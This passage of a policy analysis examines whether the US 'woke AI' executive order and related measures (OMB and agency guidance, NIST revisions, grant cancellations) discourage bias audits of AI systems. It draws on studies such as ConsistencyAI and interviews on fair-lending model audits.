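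Neither measuring the gap nor running a dialect audit would breach the order. The law firm Ogletree notes that this type of analysis is a statistical method, not a theory of liability. It can therefore also help reveal intentional discrimination, which Trump says he opposes. Someone who rejects disparate-impact law entirely could still want to know the two percentages.

Whether the agency could correct the gap depends on the method. If it found that the model was marking people down for a break in employment that had no bearing on the job, it could tell the model to ignore such breaks for every applicant. It would be hard to describe this as a partisan judgment. The neutrality principle also exempts judgments that the end user prompts, and here the end user is the agency, so the developer would not have encoded any judgment.

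The agency could instead ask the vendor to raise everyone's score in the second group until the model shortlisted 12 more of them. That would bring the group's rate to 24% and the ratio to 0.8. It would also treat individuals differently because of their group, which could be unlawful under Title VII whatever the order requires. An official could plausibly call the adjustment an ideological judgment, and if the vendor hid it, the transparency exception wouldn't apply.

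A cautious vendor might avoid both corrections because either one would change the racial make-up of the shortlist, and an official might call that "manipulation" of racial representation, the term used in the order's purpose section. Ignoring an irrelevant career break hardly seems like manipulation, but a vendor can't be sure that every official will agree.

Separate measures have since weakened the agency's reasons to do the calculation. The four-fifths guideline comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. The Justice Department issued an opinion against disparate-impact claims in June 2026, and in July the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring regulations. Agencies must still use job-related selection methods and obey equal-employment law, according to NT Lakis' *OPM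 Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026).

Private employers were in a slightly different position because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's own version was still valid when OPM acted. The commission had proposed withdrawing it by August 2026, but experts said in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) that employers shouldn't take the change as permission to stop checking for unequal results. The "woke AI" order may add to the perceived drawbacks of an audit, while these measures reduce its legal benefit.

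### Does disclosure remove the risk?

Neil Chilson, who thought disclosure was enough to comply, called the order "pretty light touch". He had worried that it would be too prescriptive, but after reading it he told Oremus that those concerns were "overblown". He also rejected Secreto's comparison with Chinese censorship, arguing that the order doesn't tell companies what their models must or mustn't produce. That goes a little too far, because the truth-seeking principle requires models to answer truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty.

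Salib read the disclosure route the same way Chilson did. Rozenshtein, writing two weeks after the signing, thought the order was likely constitutional and its principles reasonable, though imperfectly worded, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025). OpenAI said it was waiting for detailed guidance but believed its work on making ChatGPT objective already met the requirements.

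If vendors believe Chilson, most of the chilling effect disappears. In the illustration, a vendor that thinks disclosure cuts the added risk from 1% to 0.1% would see its expected loss fall from $2 million to $200,000. The audit is then worth running even if managers count the contract's full value.

Mackenzie Arnold put more weight on enforcement. He thought the order would "turn out OK" if officials focused on disclosure, but said ideological pressure would be "a big misstep and bad precedent".

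Arnold's answer seems the more careful one, since the same text could support either kind of enforcement. But companies plan their budgets before enforcement begins. OMB didn't issue its guidance until December 2025, so until then vendors had to guess how strict their customers would be. The guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves, as Hickok (2026) pointed out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*.

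### Examples the order doesn't cover, and words it doesn't contain

Many of the critics' examples involve systems outside the order's binding terms. Stewart Gloster cited police face recognition, Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool and a 2007 Social Security system that flagged disability claimants. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, discussed predictive policing and an image generator that gave darker skin to 80% of the prison inmates it drew. Most of these aren't LLMs. They show why the government should test the software it uses, but not that this order would prevent such testing. EFF also cited more relevant research, which found that LLMs recommend harsher sentences and less prestigious jobs for people of colour.

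Some commentary also made the order sound stricter than it is. EFF wrote that it requires contractors to prove their LLMs are free of ideological biases "like" DEI, but the order does not place that burden of proof on them. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026) describes the order as a ban on buying models that incorporate the concepts listed in its purpose section, such as unconscious bias. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's August 2025 summary went further, stating that the order "prohibits AI models that incorporate or promote" those concepts, as though it applied to everyone.

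These mistakes matter because a chilling effect depends on the rule people think they face. A manager at a small company is more likely to read a one-page summary than the Federal Register. If the summary describes unconscious bias as a prohibited concept, the manager may well decide that it is too risky to commission an audit report that mentions it. Rufo's account of the order, which treats the same list as the test for vendors, could frighten the manager just as much. Critics who repeat that reading as a warning can therefore help deter the audits they want to protect.

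## What has happened since, and does it bear the warnings out?

On 11 December 2025, OMB director Russell Vought issued a memorandum on how agencies should apply the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Its rules are milder than the order's critics had feared.

In his restatement, Vought also cut the order's phrase "ideological dogmas such as DEI" off at "dogmas". He never mentions DEI, and he doesn't repeat the list of suspect concepts from the order's purpose section. A contracting officer who works only from the memorandum would have no reason to object to an audit report that mentions unconscious bias. The order still contains those words, though, and a stricter official could go back to them.

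### What vendors have to hand over

Agencies must ask every LLM vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary "card" about the model, system or data, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Developers usually write the first three anyway. A model card often includes test scores, but Vought doesn't specify which tests, so a vendor can meet the minimum without running a new audit.

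An agency that wants more assurance can ask for more information, including system prompts, details of content filters and the results of the vendor's own bias evaluations. Vought's example of an evaluation is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". An evaluator might ask a model to defend a Republican tax plan, then a Democratic one, and compare the answers. Vought doesn't define bias, so a vendor could also submit a comparison of how its model treats job applicants of different races. He comes closest to asking for a test of group differences when he writes that some agencies will need benchmarks in several languages.

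The memorandum neither forbids nor requires fairness audits, but it steers vendors towards political tests. It also exempts tests and standards that agencies develop for general use, so the order's purchasing terms don't stop NIST from publishing a method for measuring racial disparities.

Agencies should follow the same documentation rules for image and voice generators where feasible. Vought gives no specific advice on programs that only score applicants or match faces, which many of the critics' examples involve. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

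### The Energy Department's bias tests

At least one department has used the order's purchasing rules to demand more bias testing. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of 8 May on how to apply Vought's memorandum, says the department's contracting officers should include "mandatory bias testing and mitigation plan submission" in the requirements for AI contracts. Before asking for bids, staff must also assess the system's implications for civil rights and decide what bias testing it needs. The system must then undergo validation tests, including tests for bias, before operational use.

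The letter defines algorithmic bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes" and links it to the government's duty to serve all citizens equitably. This definition is much closer to the fairness researchers' meaning than to Rufo's. But the only bias test the letter names is "prompt-pair bias analysis", the method Vought suggested for political topics, so a vendor might try to comply by running political tests alone.

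A vendor selling to the Energy Department could lose the sale by refusing to test. This is evidence against the broadest form of Venkatasubramanian's warning that agencies might evaluate their AI less. The vendor in the earlier illustration had the opposite incentive, and cancelled an audit because the audit might lose it a federal contract.

The order doesn't deserve all the credit. Vought's memorandum contains no general requirement for bias testing or a civil rights assessment. The letter takes its category of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that affect civil rights or access to jobs and housing, from a separate OMB memorandum of April 2025. The letter also has a large gap, because it doesn't yet apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories. Officials left these contracts out because they found it complicated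 to apply the policy to research.

### Old contracts and the case of Grok

The Energy Department's letter is only a written demand, and in March 2026 Merve Hickok doubted that the government was enforcing its rules at all. Her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has pressed OMB for years for stricter rules on buying AI. Her main complaint was that agencies have to add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most major developers already had contracts.

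xAI, for example, signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply its Grok model for $0.42 per agency. That contract would run until about March 2027, only nine months before the memorandum expires. Vought did set a limit, because agencies should add the terms before they use any option to extend a contract, but an agency could plead impracticability even then.

On self-evaluation by vendors, Hickok added that an earlier OMB memorandum required independent evaluation of AI that agencies buy, which the new one doesn't mention. A vendor can write a model card so general that the agency learns very little from it. According to Hickok, xAI's card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias". She also worried that users' complaints would go to the vendor and not to the government. This is only partly right, because Vought told agencies to set up their own processes for staff to report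 violations.

Grok is Hickok's main evidence of weak enforcement. A coalition that included her organisation told OMB that the model was neither objective nor neutral, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its Holocaust-denial talking points. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote that the administration had imposed none, and that Grok was still available on a Pentagon platform with more than 3 million users.

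Eight months after the signing, the critics were complaining that the government had been too lenient with a vendor. This doesn't support the prediction that officials would use the order to punish companies, but it may not reassure companies much either. A developer could reasonably suspect that officials would be harder on a model with left-leaning answers than they had been on Grok. The Grok case doesn't show whether they would be, because nobody was accusing Grok of promoting DEI.

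### The Pentagon's templates

The Defense Department issued its guidance on 20 October 2026, more than seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies. John Tenaglia, who runs the department's contracting policy, told its buyers that they must comply with the order and gave them three templates, Harper reported. The office that wants the software uses the first to choose which disclosures to require from the vendor. The second and third contain wording for the request for bids and the contract.

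Each part of the department can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. This flexibility could help a unit that wants to test a model for racial disparities, but two military buyers could also ask the same vendor for different evidence, so the uncertainty Ferraro complained about in 2025 remains. Harper doesn't mention any rule that requires or forbids testing for differences between groups.

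### NIST's unfinished revision

NIST was slow to act on the AI Action Plan's recommendation to edit its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). In August 2026, 13 months after the plan came out, the framework's web version carried a notice that a revision was in progress.

The passages on harmful bias were still in place that summer. A chapter of the framework, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), divides bias into three categories:

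- **Systemic bias** can come from an organisation's practices, from datasets or from the wider society.
- **Computational and statistical bias** often comes from samples that don't represent the population.
- **Human-cognitive bias** comes from how people interpret a system's output or think about its purpose.

All three can occur without prejudice or any intention to discriminate, according to the chapter.

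How much of this survives will depend on what the editors count as DEI. They could delete the chapter's references to "equity" and to "diversity of input" without changing its advice on measurement. If they followed the order's purpose section, they would cut much more, because systemic and human-cognitive bias resemble two concepts it lists, systemic racism and unconscious bias. Statistical bias would be hard to remove in either case, since an unrepresentative sample is a problem for any model.

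NIST has meanwhile continued to build on the existing text. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a guide to trustworthy AI for critical infrastructure, which will use the framework's definitions of the characteristics of trustworthy systems. Fairness is one of those characteristics, but the paper's examples, such as secure plant monitoring and fail-safe robots, don't mention bias.

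In its letter, the Energy Department told vendors that their AI systems must comply with NIST's framework guidance, which still included the bias chapter at the time. If NIST deletes the chapter when it finishes the revision, those vendors will have less official advice on how to run the tests the department demands.

### Research money

The largest documented loss to researchers began before the order. On 18 April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university computer science, started cancelling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including some for work on DEI and misinformation. By the end of May it had cancelled more than a thousand. Those grants covered many fields, so the total doesn't show how much work on AI bias stopped.

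The first court rulings on the grant cancellations were split. In June 2025, in *Thakur v. Trump*, a federal judge in California ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers. In August, in *New York v. National Science Foundation*, a judge in New York refused a similar request from 16 states. Both lawsuits began before Trump signed the "woke AI" order, and the cancellations are part of the administration's wider campaign against DEI.

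### A demographic test that cites the order

Some researchers have used the order as a reason to study how models treat different groups. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) built a test of whether an LLM gives people different facts depending on who they are. They argued that the order's truth-seeking principle implies that factual answers should stay the same whoever asks. The order doesn't require this, but it is a reasonable reading of a demand for objectivity.

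In the main experiment, in November 2025, they asked 25 LLMs for five facts about each of 15 politically relevant topics. They put each question to each model 100 times, adding a description of a different fictional American each time, for a total of 37,500 prompts. The descriptions included details such as age, sex, education and occupation, and came from a large set of profiles that matches the US population.

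A program then turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the vectors using cosine similarity. For vectors *a* and *b*, this is (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The models' scores ranged from 0.6719 to 0.9137, with a mean of 0.8555. Grok-4 was the most consistent.

An LLM rarely gives the same answer twice, even to the same person. As a control, the researchers gave each model the same description of the user 100 times to see how much its answers varied when the description didn't change. They also measured how much the names in two answers overlapped. If two answers each mention five people or places and have three in common, the overlap is three out of seven different names, or 0.43. They concluded that describing the user could change the content of an answer as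 well as its style.

Banyas and colleagues acknowledged that they were not checking whether the facts in the answers were true. Two answers can have very similar vectors even if one gets an important number wrong, and a model that gave everyone the same false answer would score well. Grok's first place illustrates this problem, given what Hickok's coalition said about its claims. The researchers also used the mean score as their benchmark threshold, so some models were bound to fall below it however good they all were.

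The study is encouraging but small evidence about the chilling effect. It began as a hackathon project at Duke University, so the order may have given the researchers a useful argument for the project rather than the original idea. They also tested the models from outside and had no federal contract to protect. The study does show that researchers can present a demographic audit in the administration's vocabulary. A company's fairness team might be able to do the same.

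### Why banks keep testing

Companies may also keep testing because someone checks whether they do. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how American lenders look for discrimination in their algorithms. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a designated team for this work. Earlier research had found that such teams don't always exist in other industries.

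The lenders first sort their models by risk and look more closely at those that directly affect customers. Staff then review the information that goes into each model. One regulator described lists in which "red" variables are forbidden, "yellow" ones need more analysis and "green" ones are clearly connected to whether someone will repay. The riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, also go through a disparate-impact review. Beyond these common steps, the methods varied widely, as did firms' efforts to find less discriminatory alternatives.

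Supervision was the main reason for all this. Financial regulators can send examiners into a bank to look for lending discrimination even if nobody has complained. In employment, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission relies almost entirely on complaints from people who think they have suffered discrimination, but a rejected applicant often can't know that an algorithm was at fault.

This suggests that fairness audits depend heavily on whether an official asks to see them. The "woke AI" order doesn't remove any bank examiner. It probably matters less here than a separate measure the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took after the interviews, which removed disparate-impact liability from its main rule on equal credit. As Black and colleagues noted, courts have consistently found that the underlying statute still prohibits disparate impact, so lenders could face private lawsuits even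 if examiners lose interest.

The interviews took place before that change, and the researchers found participants largely through their own contacts, so the study can't show whether banks have cut back since. It does suggest that if regulators stop asking about disparities and banks' fairness teams shrink, the cause will be weaker supervision, not a rule about which chatbots the government may buy.

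### Measuring a chilling effect

Neither the fair-lending interviews nor ConsistencyAI measures whether companies run fewer bias audits than they did before July 2025. A count alone couldn't show whether the order caused any change, because the grant cancellations, the congressional subpoenas and the changes to disparate-impact law happened at around the same time. A better test would compare companies that sell LLMs to the government with similar companies that don't.

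Suppose the federal vendors ran 40 audits in total in the year before the order and 30 in the year after, while the other companies went from 40 to 32. The vendors' total fell by ten, but the other companies' total fell by eight with no contracts at stake, so only the extra two would point to the purchasing rule. Even that estimate could be too low if the order also scared companies that hoped to win federal contracts later into running fewer audits.

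Published audits would be a poor substitute for the companies' own records. Vought's memorandum lets agencies ask for the results of bias evaluations but doesn't require anyone to publish them, so a company could double or abandon its testing without outsiders noticing.
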